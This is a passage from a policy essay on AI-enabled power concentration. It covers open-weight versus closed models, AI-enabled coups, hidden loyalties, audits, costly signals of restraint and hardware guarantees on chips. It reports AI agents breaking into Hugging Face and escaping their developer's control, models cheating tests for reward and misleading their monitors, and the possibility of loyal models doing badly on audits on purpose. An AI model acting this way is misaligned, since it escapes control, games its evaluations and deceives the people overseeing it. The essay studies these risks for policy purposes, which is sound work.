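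Some evidence suggests that older models are good at this kind of search. In *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, Iozzo found that open-weight models did worse than Anthropic's Opus on harder programs, but that better supporting software closed most of the gap. Two British government pilot schemes using frontier AI helped find and repair more than 1,000 weaknesses in government systems, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Much of what the NCSC recommends needs no AI, such as disconnecting systems that don't have to be online, replacing passwords with passkeys and keeping tested backups. But it also wants organisations to repair flaws within hours, which most could probably do only with AI.

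A weaker model can also help after a break-in. When Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, was attacked, it asked closed frontier models for help, but their safeguards made them refuse. It used one of the GLM models instead, according to @IT. The attackers may well have been OpenAI's agents, which got into Hugging Face's production database in 2026. If so, Hugging Face made good use of an open-weight model against some of the most capable systems in existence, though too late to keep them out. The case also shows a weakness of paid access, since the seller's safeguards can block a customer's request for help in an emergency.

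Outside computing, Amodei's argument is stronger in some fields than in others. A country with older AI might build as many drones as the holder of frontier AI if it had more factories. A person trying to judge whether an AI system is manipulating them has no software flaw to repair in advance, and a weaker model might not recognise the manipulation.

The lag between the best closed models and open-weight models can help defenders or attackers, depending on who is attacking. AISI treats it as time to prepare, because organisations that can use the best closed models can find and repair flaws before criminals get an open-weight model of the same quality. Haigh expects open models as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra during 2027. But if the holder of the best model is the attacker, the same few months give it time to exploit flaws that nobody else can find, because everyone else has an older model.

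### Making companies sell what they use

Cotra proposes a law that would require AI companies to let anyone buy any model they use internally, with a third party checking that they comply. The leading company could then no longer build a hidden lead by keeping its best model for its own research. Rivals could use the model to catch up, and governments and network owners could use it to protect themselves from its maker. Cotra also considered trying to keep several companies level with each other, but thinks this would be hard to arrange and would leave each of them less time to make its systems safe.

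The rule would do the most to narrow gaps in ability and the least to narrow gaps in the number of copies each side can run. A company could run a million copies for itself and have only enough computing power left to sell a few thousand, or it could set a price that only large firms could pay. To be effective, the rule would probably need to reserve a minimum share of computing power for outside customers and cap the price.

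Regulators would also have to decide what counts as the same model. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests in tests that used tricks to get round its safeguards, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, and its own staff could work with a version that refuses much less. If the law allowed such differences, the company would keep an advantage in the capabilities that worry outsiders, but banning them would force companies to sell dangerous capabilities to anyone who paid.

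The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026 are a hard case for the proposal. If testing counted as internal use, Anthropic and OpenAI would have had to immediately sell the unreleased models that found them, and any buyer could have looked for the same weaknesses before the owners of vulnerable systems had switched to safer standards. Otherwise, each company could have kept both the model and its discoveries private, and might have gone on calling its use testing indefinitely.

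Delaying the wide release of a new model might be a reasonable compromise. Companies could offer it first to the people who maintain important software and then, after a fixed number of weeks, to everyone. Anthropic did something similar with Mythos, but it chose the early partners itself. Konwinski objects to companies assuming they have the right to make such decisions. A public body could choose the partners instead.

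Cotra's rule would also do little to constrain a government. Under the rule, the export order of June 2026 might have forced Anthropic itself to stop using Mythos and Fable, while the government remained free to use whatever it could obtain.

### When small groups get the same tools

The main argument against spreading powerful technology is that some people would use it to kill. In his 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, he imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Cities would probably not survive, because governments can't watch everyone and at least a few people would want to use such a bomb regardless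 of what happened to them.

Bostrom claims only that nobody can be confident that the urn of possible inventions contains no "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. If AI is one, or helps people to make one, the number of people with access matters a lot. Suppose each user has a one-in-a-billion chance per year of both attempting mass murder with the technology and succeeding. The chance of a disaster in a given year is then one in a million with 1,000 vetted users and 63 per cent with a billion users.

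Amodei worries most about biological weapons. He argues that, until now, the people able to release a plague have been highly trained, with careers and a lot to lose, and have rarely wanted to. AI could give the same ability to someone who has the motive but not the training. Anthropic's tests in mid-2025 suggested that its models might already be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas.

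Closed models have safeguards against misuse, which Amodei admits are imperfect. Open-weight models have much weaker ones, and anyone with the weights can remove them. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dangerous biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that the model blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than comparable American models.

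One reply is that making a biological or nuclear weapon takes equipment, materials and practical skill as well as instructions, so the obstacles are much greater than for an attack on software, as @IT notes. Amodei answers that AI can guide an untrained person through each step over weeks or months and help when something goes wrong. This might reduce the need for skill, but not for materials, which governments could control more strictly without restricting AI. In a study from MIT, 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order supplied the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus, and no American federal rule requires them to check orders.

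Amodei thinks the best objection, though he has rarely heard it, is that few of the people who could misuse AI in this way may try. The work takes patience, the killer might be infected too, and a disease can't easily be aimed at particular people. In the example above, if the chance per user were one in a trillion instead of one in a billion, the yearly risk with a billion users would fall from 63 per cent to 0.1 per cent. Nobody knows the true chance, and Amodei thinks it is reckless to assume it is low when one successful attack could kill millions.

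Buterin would respond by building defences that make the attack fail. Amodei supports research on defences such as air purification and rapid vaccines but expects little from them for now, because a disease spreads by itself while people have to detect it, make a vaccine and distribute it. This objection is weaker for air purification, since filters and lamps work before anyone detects an outbreak. But installing them in most public buildings would take years, while a developer can publish model weights in an afternoon.

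Bostrom's remedies include far more surveillance and a stronger form of world government, which would give somebody the kind of power that wide distribution is meant to prevent. Restricting only the most dangerous knowledge would have fewer drawbacks. Developers who publish weights could leave the riskiest biology out of a model's training, because a country doesn't need it to run an economy or protect its networks. Its scientists would need some of that biology to develop vaccines, but they could get it through supervised, paid access. Developers can't make the same division in cybersecurity, because a model that can find software flaws for owners to repair can also find them for thieves.

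## What can restrain the sole holder from within?

Restricting the most dangerous knowledge to vetted people protects the public from would-be mass murderers, but it also makes the public depend on whoever does the vetting. If a sole holder does the vetting, its own employees may be best placed to stop it, because leaders need other people to carry out their plans. A president cannot fight a war alone, and chief executives have so far needed engineers to train frontier models.

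### Why rulers have needed other people

In March 1920 rebel soldiers occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist official, chancellor of Germany. Workers across the country went on strike, senior civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, and officials at the central bank refused to release money. Kapp gave up after four days.

A coup depends mainly on what soldiers do. In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson cites Naunihal Singh's argument in *Seizing Power* that soldiers mostly want to avoid fighting one another, so they side with whoever they expect to win. Plotters therefore try to look as if they have already won, for example by seizing a radio station and announcing that the generals support them. If no general objects, each officer assumes that the others have accepted the new government. A tenth of an army can take over a country this way,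 even if most of the other soldiers preferred the old leader. Keeping power is harder, because a country can't function unless people go to work. After one coup in Ghana, discontent was so widespread that the officers eventually made way for a more democratic government.

Established democracies hardly ever have military coups, but they are more vulnerable to an *executive coup*, in which an elected leader removes the checks on the office one at a time, as happened in Venezuela. Such a leader can replace people who refuse to help, but this takes time and attracts attention. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate affair. The attorney general and his deputy both refused and left office, and the next official in line carried out the order. The refusals caused such an outcry that Nixon had to accept a new prosecutor.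 Nixon resigned less than ten months later.

### How AI could make those people unnecessary

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways advanced AI could let a small group seize power with little human help.

The simplest way to lose internal restraints is to have an AI workforce that openly obeys one leader. If Nixon's justice department had run on such systems, nobody would have resigned rather than carry out his order. This could happen without a plot, because a president is the lawful commander of the armed forces and can plausibly ask that military robots follow presidential orders. If a rival is arming quickly, the government may deploy the robots before anyone has settled what they should do when an order breaks the law. Davidson told AXRP that programming them simply to follow the president might be entirely legal in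 the United States today. Strikes would also achieve less, since AI could do the strikers' work.

An AI system might instead have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve the institution that uses it while advancing one person's interests. Forethought considers leaders of AI projects the greatest risk, because ministries and armies may come to depend on their products. For now, building in such a loyalty would be hard to hide from colleagues, and the deceptive models that researchers have trained are crude and easy to detect. Colleagues would be much less of an obstacle if AI did most of the engineering.

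Exclusive access could be dangerous even if no ministry or army used AI. A few executives or officials might have AI far better than anyone else's at political strategy, hacking and weapons design. They could use it to outmanoeuvre opponents in an otherwise ordinary power struggle, or to develop weapons without human staff who might reveal the work.

All three routes require AI well beyond what existed when the report came out in April 2025. Models can now break into hardened networks unaided, as GPT-6 Astra did in AISI's test, but no army has replaced its soldiers with machines. Exclusive access is probably the nearest danger, because companies already use models that outsiders cannot buy.

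### AI that obeys the law instead of its owner

If AI replaces the people who might refuse an order, developers could train the AI to refuse it. Cotra would require companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. Internal controls would make it hard for the chief executive or anyone else to retrain a model secretly, and a third party would verify compliance. If a president ordered such a system to arrest the opposition, every copy would refuse, as Nixon's attorney general did when told to fire the Watergate special prosecutor.

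The law doesn't forbid everything that could help a coup. Forethought notes that giving a model a hidden loyalty may not be illegal, so developers would have to prohibit it separately. An executive coup can also be largely lawful. Once a president's allies control the legislature and the courts, they can legalise an order that the AI would previously have refused.

In a constitutional crisis, the authorities disagree about what the law is, and developers would have to decide in advance whose reading the AI follows. If it follows the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, those people gain power over everyone else. If it always defers to a court, the judges could stage a coup, because a perfectly obedient army would follow a supreme court that declared itself the government, while human soldiers would probably ignore it. If the AI interprets the text for itself, somebody may find a loophole.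 Forethought leaves the choice open and recommends testing models on as many strange cases as possible.

Refusal by AI systems may not be enough to stop a coup. Davidson points out that if 10 per cent of a country's military AI were secretly loyal to a plotter, and the other 90 per cent did nothing whenever the law was in dispute, the coup would succeed. To prevent it, the 90 per cent would have to fight, and developers would have to trust them to recognise the legitimate government. Many people would find such an army more frightening than an obedient one. Forethought suggests, more tentatively, that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, so that only human soldiers could put down a rebellion. This rule would require less legal judgement, although the weapons would still have to tell citizens from invaders.

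### Auditors and rival suppliers

Independent auditors could check whether a model obeys the law and whether it has a hidden loyalty. Forethought wants them to have access to the model's internals, training data and development records. The developer would also divide the work among separate teams and have several people review each change. It could store a digital fingerprint of the finished model in several places, which would reveal later tampering but not a loyalty built in before then.

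A sole holder would be especially hard to audit, because the auditor's AI would be weaker than the model it was examining. A model with a hidden loyalty might also deliberately do badly on tests of its abilities. Developers may resist audits too. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member, has criticised OpenAI for trying to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments don't yet require, including a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents.

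Governments could limit the damage from a hidden loyalty by buying military AI from several companies. With five equal suppliers, one dishonest company would control a fifth of the forces. Davidson thinks that could still be enough to seize power if the other four-fifths did not intervene, so each supplier's systems would also have to monitor the others'. The suppliers would also need to be independent, because if all five designed their weapons with the same company's AI, that company could compromise all five.

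A sole holder has no comparable competitor, so a government could only pair the holder's system with an older one from someone else. The older system might perform worse in a war, but it could still report an obvious coup attempt.

### The same tools for legislatures and courts

A president advised by the best AI in the world would have a large advantage over a legislature without it. Forethought therefore recommends giving the public the same access as the head of state to AI that is good at strategy. At a minimum, legislators from several parties, auditors and many of the developer's staff should have that access. An opposition party could then use the AI to work out which safeguards an emergency decree would quietly remove. Because AI for designing weapons is too dangerous to share this widely, legislative committees and other government bodies would supervise its use instead.

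A legislature could guarantee this access by law, and a developer could write it into government contracts. But a president who could run a million copies of a model would still outmatch a committee that could run only a hundred. The executive could also cut off access, as it did to foreigners in June 2026. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* describes the ability to decide who gets frontier AI as a new form of power. Whoever has that power is unlikely to willingly give it to a legislature.

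### How many fingers on the button

Forethought also wants a rule that no single person can command enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup. Armies could put each officer in charge of a small group of weapons, so that a general could move a large force only through many human subordinates. Or they could require several senior people to approve any order for a large force to act together, perhaps with a court able to veto it.

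If five officials each had a one-in-five chance of approving an illegal order, and decided independently, all five would approve it about once in 3,000 times. A leader who could appoint all five would be much more likely to get their approval. The rule therefore works only if the leader can't easily choose or dismiss the officials. Waiting for approval also takes time, and generals facing a faster enemy would press for exceptions. A company with a large fleet of general-purpose robots might be able to turn them into an army, so Forethought would apply similar limits to such fleets.

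An off-switch could provide a last defence against machines that had joined a coup. People would control it remotely, and it would work regardless of how the AI behaved. But plotters who got hold of it could use it to stop the machines that stood in their way.

### A supplier that refuses

Companies and governments can also restrain each other by refusing to do business. In 2025, Forethought considered contracts a promising check on governments, because a government can't change a supplier's terms on its own. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon soon tested this view.

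The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 and in September insisted on access for all lawful uses, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, which summarises a court filing by Anthropic. The company agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, declared the company a supply chain risk, a label historically reserved for foreign adversaries, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. Military contractors were told to cut commercial ties with Anthropic.

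Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought the agreement left room for surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws to designate it a supply risk. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the designation under one law was illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism of the government. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that Lin also saw a contradiction in the government's case, because days before calling Anthropic a risk, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its technology.

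In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but the ruling doesn't bar the rest of the federal government from using it (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Anthropic has asked for a rehearing. Morse expects the full court to grant one, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

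Anthropic's refusal kept Claude out of uses that the company opposed, but did much less to restrain the Pentagon, which had another supplier within hours. A sole holder would be much harder to replace, so its refusal would restrain the government more. But the government would also have a stronger reason to compel it, as Hegseth proposed doing with Anthropic.

If the appeals ruling stands, it could also discourage companies from building AI that refuses certain orders, because they could lose their defence business even if the refusals protect the public. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic might alter Claude to block uses the department considered necessary, even if the company had good intentions. This fear resembles Forethought's worry about hidden loyalties, although Lin found that Anthropic had no backdoor into the models in national security systems.

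### Prosecutors and regulators

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, alleges that the company misled the public about safety and that its testing is a public nuisance. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

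California wants a court to order changes, take away any profits from the alleged misconduct and impose a penalty of $2,500 per violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. An order to change how it tests its models would matter far more. No court has ruled. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

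The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sent Anthropic and OpenAI 50-page demands for documents in October. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies, according to Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives*. The commission's powers cover unfair or deceptive practices, so a company that treated its customers honestly while building a decisive advantage might break no consumer law.

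Investigators also rely heavily on what companies disclose. OpenAI itself announced the Hugging Face attack and provided the figure of 80 incidents. Bonta says the full extent of OpenAI's violations is unknown because the company has not been transparent. A subpoena can force a company to hand over documents, but someone first has to suspect there is something to find.

### Models that only insiders can see

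In August 2026 Anthropic described a model, called only Model 2, that its staff used heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. The company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic said it routinely trains exploratory models for internal use. Model 2 was a smaller advance than Mythos.

On 24 November, Axios reported that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that the companies' strongest unreleased models were safe to release. The report, summarised in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, cited more than two dozen people. Training had taught some models to cheat on tests for rewards, and the most advanced ones reportedly gave misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. Some employees thought the companies could fix this, while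 others wanted them to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some feared that executives would put profits before safety.

Anthropic said that a model can be dangerous even if outsiders never use it, and that it might delay or withhold releases despite the cost. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, Anthropic had also delayed the start of training for a recent model so that it could strengthen security.

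Keeping a dangerous model internal stops customers from misusing it, but it also gives the company the exclusive access that Forethought worries about. The public then depends even more on the company's staff and board.

Employees can resign, and several did in February 2026, some over ethical concerns, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026). But people who leave can no longer see what the company is building. Those who spoke to Axios in November could stay in their jobs, and their warnings soon reached Congress. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, Representative Greg Casar said Americans deserved to hear from the employees directly.

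Legislatures could make such disclosures safer by providing secure reporting channels and protecting whistleblowers from retaliation. These measures help only if enough employees know what is going on, and a company could restrict its strongest model to a handful of people. Forethought suggests that the AI could alert independent outsiders when someone asks it to help with a coup. Somebody would have to distinguish real plots from researchers' tests and misunderstandings, and a model with a hidden loyalty presumably wouldn't send an alert.

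A board can dismiss the chief executive, but it relies on executives for much of its information and may not be able to run the company without them. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within days. The staff prevailed because the company could not operate without them. If AI had been doing their jobs, the outcome would have depended on who controlled the AI.

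Forethought would give board members access to the same AI as executives, and train that AI not to help executives escape the board's oversight. It also wants employees to keep some influence after AI can replace them. They would have to secure that influence soon, while threatening to leave still gives them bargaining power.

### If nobody stages a coup

Many of these checks may be too slow. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* warns that elections might have little influence if AI made progress very fast. If a century of progress took a decade, as MacAskill and Moorhouse think possible, a four-year term would contain 40 years of it. Regulators also tend to act late. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) cites an MIT survey which found that AI rules concentrate on systems already in use, after the important design choices have been made.

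Courts can sometimes move quickly. Judge Lin temporarily blocked the measures against Anthropic within four weeks, but the wider dispute is still unresolved after nine months, more than twice the time between the releases of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. Rules that developers build into AI before a crisis would avoid this delay, which is a good reason to start on them early.

In *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, Hadshar argues that power could also become concentrated without anyone planning it. Competing companies might release extremely persuasive AI before anyone had a defence against it, leaving most people unable to judge their own interests. Or AI companies might grow so capable that governments could no longer keep up. Losing one check makes the others easier to lose. For example, voters who can't get reliable information are less able to defend the courts.

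80,000 Hours illustrates this with a fictional scenario about an American council of officials and AI executives. By 2032, AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. When the president tries to block a merger between two of them, the council's economic models predict a collapse, and the president's proposal fails. By 2035, the executives could seize control but have no need to. Limits on who commands robots would not have helped, because nobody used force. An audit might have helped, because the council's AI was quietly favouring one company.

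A government that no longer needs its people's work or taxes may also care less about what they want. One reader of Hadshar's notes objected that Norway stayed democratic and shared its wealth after finding oil. Norway is only one case, though, and oil never came close to replacing Norwegians' work.

California is a more recent test. The state attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI anyway. But Californians still do most of the state's work and still elect its attorney general.

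## Can the sole holder bind itself or share control?

Courts, voters and whistleblowers may limit what a holder does in its own country, but they have less reason to protect foreigners. Other states would want the holder to promise not to dominate them, and would need a reason to believe that promise. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could give them that reason. Under the strategy they call *restraint*, the United States would not threaten other states' survival, even if its AI made that easy. It could still keep its lead and press other countries over trade.

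The United States might want to show restraint for its own safety. A rival that expects the United States to dominate it later has a reason to attack now, and the war would badly hurt even the winner. Patell and Guest note that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the peace rather than to win a war. They address their proposals to the government, although companies build the AI, partly because rivals may not distinguish between the two. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated AlphaGo, the Go-playing system built by Google's DeepMind, as evidence of American state power.

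### Four ways to make a promise costly

Rivals learn little from a promise that costs nothing. A *costly signal* is an action whose cost reveals a government's intentions or gives it a reason to keep its word. Patell and Guest distinguish four kinds:

- *Tying hands*: the government pays later, and only if it breaks its promise. A president who publicly vows to respect other countries' sovereignty would damage the country's reputation by attacking one.
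- *Sunk costs*: the government pays now, whatever it does later. Mobilising troops costs money even if no war follows.
- *Installment costs*: the government keeps paying in the future, whatever it does. A country with a base on an ally's territory has to maintain it every year.
- *Reducible costs*: the government pays now and recovers the money if it keeps its word. It could deposit assets with a third party that would return them only if it attacked nobody.

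Sunk and installment costs are poor signals of restraint here, because an aggressive government would accept them too. Suppose domination is worth 100 to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one, and either would lose 30 in a preventive war. Both would gladly give up 20 to make a gesture that prevented the war. The aggressive government would make the gesture unless it meant giving up more than 130, but the restrained one would refuse to give up more than 30, because it would lose less in the war. Rivals therefore can't tell from the gesture which government they face.

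Tying hands and reducible costs can reassure rivals, because a government avoids the loss by keeping its promise. If an aggressive government values domination at 100, it will break its promise when the penalty is 60, because it still comes out 40 ahead, but keep it when the penalty is 120, because breaking it would leave it 20 worse off. A penalty of 60 would be enough to restrain a milder government that valued domination at 40, but rivals can't be sure they are dealing with a mild one. To reassure them fully, the penalty has to exceed what the most aggressive government they might face would gain from domination.

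### Why the penalty may stop working

Patell and Guest's *power shift problem* is that a penalty may look large today but trivial once the holder has its advantage. A deposit of $1 trillion is about 3 per cent of a year's output for a $30 trillion economy. If AI made the economy ten times larger, the deposit would be about 0.3 per cent of output, while domination might be worth more than ever. Damage to the country's reputation might not matter much either. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a country that has outgrown the rest of the world needs other countries' goodwill less.

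The government's aims may also change, which Patell and Guest call the *type shift problem*. Voters may replace a restrained president with an aggressive one, or the same president may become more aggressive once domination is within reach. If each election had a 20 per cent chance of producing an aggressive president, three elections would have a 49 per cent chance of producing at least one.

In their model, a rival refrains from attacking only if

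p ≤ c / V

where p is the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive, c is what a preventive war would cost the rival, and V is what the rival would lose if the holder dominated it. If war would cost 30 and domination 100, the rival accepts a risk of up to 30 per cent. If it could stop the leader by sabotage at a cost of 5, it accepts only 5 per cent.

The formula assumes that the penalty would not deter the new government. A penalty large enough to deter the most aggressive government would also deter a restrained government's successor. A change of aims is therefore dangerous mainly if the penalty was too small from the start, or if a later president wants domination more than anyone expected.

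### Removing the option

A *foreclosure guarantee* is a step that would make it impossible, or at least very difficult, for the United States to dominate others later. The United States could build AI that lacks the abilities needed for domination, such as designing new weapons, or AI that has them but refuses to use them against other states.

The sole holder cannot currently guarantee that it will bind itself or share control, because jailbreaks are common and anyone with the weights can cheaply undo a model's training to refuse requests. Rivals would have to check that nobody had altered the model since its last inspection and that the United States had no secret model elsewhere. Even a model that refused all military work might invent a sensor that engineers later used to find submarines.

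It might also help build a successor without the guarantee. Patell and Guest consider requiring each generation of AI to pass the guarantee on to the next, but people might then be unable to correct a system whose rules turned out to be wrong.

### What the United States could do now

Some measures need only new laws or policies. Developers could write respect for sovereignty into their *model specifications*, the documents that set out how a model should behave. The government could publish its rules for using AI, limit who can use versions that lack the usual restrictions, and appoint officials who have been cautious about using force.

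Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike, but it would have to draft the law carefully. A 2014 bill would have required consultation over combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An attack by AI-controlled drones might involve no soldiers and end within hours, so similar wording might not cover it. Congress could also tighten the rules on covert action, which let a president delay notice or, in extraordinary circumstances, limit it to eight congressional leaders.

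None of this would stop a determined president, but it would slow the plan down, and more people would know about it. Although private promises are easy to make, regular diplomacy would also help, because foreign officials who often meet their American counterparts are more likely to notice if American aims change. For now, the government seems unlikely to accept limits on its own AI, since the Pentagon broke with Anthropic over two restrictions on Claude.

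### Deposits, locked weapons and automatic penalties

Patell and Guest describe three stronger measures as speculative. One is an *escrow*, in which a third party would hold something valuable that the United States would forfeit if it broke its promise. If the deposit were returned on a fixed date, an aggressive government could wait until then, so Patell and Guest suggest depositing AI chips, which the United States could keep in another country permanently and use remotely. If the United States attacked someone, the host country could destroy the chips.

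Unlike the other two measures, this needs little new technology. The difficulty is finding a host that could resist American pressure, and the Gulf states probably could not. The holder might also try to seize the chips by force, but it would have to surprise the host and its main target at the same time.

*Active shields* are weapons that work only for defence. A missile might fire only after detecting an attack, or disable itself over another country's territory. The second restriction is easier to build, because the missile only has to track its own location. Determining whether an attack has taken place is much harder, and both sides would have reasons to deceive the system. Rivals would also want proof that the United States had no large stock of ordinary weapons.

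With *automatic degradation*, an American first strike would trigger a penalty, such as a power cut to military data centres, without anyone having to decide on it. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a similar mechanism, under which UN sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. But a penalty triggered by a false alarm could disable American defences during a real attack. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such limits on its sovereignty today.

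### Why uncertainty makes restraint easier

Restraint is hardest if rivals are sure that the United States will soon be able to dominate them and will want to. But they may doubt that AI can give anyone such power, that the United States is on course to get it, or that an American government would use it. In the example above, the rival attacked if it saw more than a 30 per cent chance of domination. Suppose it thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible and, if it is, an 80 per cent chance that the United States will get it. The United States then only has to convince the rival that there is less than a 54 per cent chance it would use that advantage aggressively, because 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.54 is about 0.3.

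Rivals may also expect to catch up, in which case the holder's promise would need to last only as long as its lead. That would make fixed-term deposits more useful.

This makes modest measures worth trying now, but the uncertainty may not last. If one country's AI began to improve far faster than anyone else's, rivals would no longer have the first two doubts, just when the promise mattered most. Some signals could also reduce the uncertainty. Patell and Guest warn that new rules for secret weapons designed by AI might lead rivals to conclude that the United States expects to have such weapons soon.

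### Chips that could enforce a limit

If rivals could verify what the holder's chips were doing, they would not have to rely on its word. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design, known as flexHEG, that puts each AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second chip called a guarantee processor. Everything going into or out of the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could encrypt data and sign statements with a secret key. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase the key and could also destroy the AI chip.

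Thousands of these devices could combine their records and state that a model took less than a certain amount of computation to train, without revealing the exact figure or how the model worked. They could also enforce a rule that several states must approve any very large training run:

1. Each device counts the calculations it performs and signs the total.
2. The devices working on the same model add their totals together.
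3. If the sum reaches the agreed limit, they check for a licence signed by every approving state.
4. If a signature is missing, they stop.

The states would also have to agree on changes to the rules. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that each version of the rules could expire after about three months, so that nobody could keep using an old one. But one state could then shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign the next version. To prevent this, a majority could be allowed to extend the existing rules. With only three approving states, though, two could still threaten the third with a shutdown. A state that had secretly broken the locks on its own chips could do even more damage by letting the rules expire, because only the other states' chips would shut down.

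#### The unsolved technical parts

The enclosure would have to withstand a government that owned the chip and could work on it for months. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that the guarantee processor should resist physical attacks that get through the enclosure. States would also worry about hidden flaws in the design. One solution is for two rival blocs each to supply a guarantee processor. The device would work only if both processors gave the same output. Aarne and Petrie think the extra cost might rise from 5 per cent of the chip's price to 10 per cent.

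Inspectors could test a random sample of new devices. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices and inspectors tested one in every 1,000, they would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one that had been tampered with. Sampling therefore helps against a secret training run, which needs many chips. But someone who wanted to steal a model might need to tamper with only one device, and inspectors would have a one-in-1,000 chance of testing it.

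What a limit should measure is also unsettled. A limit on computation is fairly easy to check, but better algorithms let developers get more from the same amount. A limit on ability would be more useful, but a developer could train a model to do badly on the tests. And monitoring at the chip level can't distinguish some dangerous uses, such as hunting for software flaws to exploit, from harmless ones.

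Governments would still have to find secret data centres and track existing powerful chips that lack guarantee processors. Petrie and Aarne's team wrote in April 2025 that a very secure version could take several years to develop. Cameras, seals and existing chips' security features could provide a weaker version sooner.

#### Would a leader accept the limits?

Aarne and Petrie distinguish two guarantees that states might offer. A *balance of power guarantee* would keep any state from getting too far ahead, for example by limiting computation or requiring leaders to share their models. A *sovereignty guarantee* would let the leader pull ahead as long as it did not build weapons that threatened others' survival. Leaders would prefer a sovereignty guarantee because they could keep most of the benefits. Followers have good reason to prefer a balance of power guarantee, because by the time the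 leader invented a weapon that the agreement didn't cover, they might be too weak to renegotiate.

Whether states kept to an agreement would depend on how much they wanted to win. Suppose each side values the present balance at 1, winning the race at 1.5, and either losing or a catastrophe at 0. If breaking the agreement first gives a 75 per cent chance of winning, doing so is worth 1.125, so each side is tempted. A 12 per cent risk that the renewed race ends in catastrophe would lower that to 0.99, making it slightly better to keep the agreement. For similar values, Aarne and Petrie put the risk needed to remove the temptation at about 10 per cent.

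But some governments may value winning far more highly if it means lasting domination. At a value of 3, the perceived risk of catastrophe would have to be above 56 per cent. This kind of agreement is therefore weakest where a counterweight is most needed, unless states can detect a breach early enough that the first to break it gains little.

### One project with several owners

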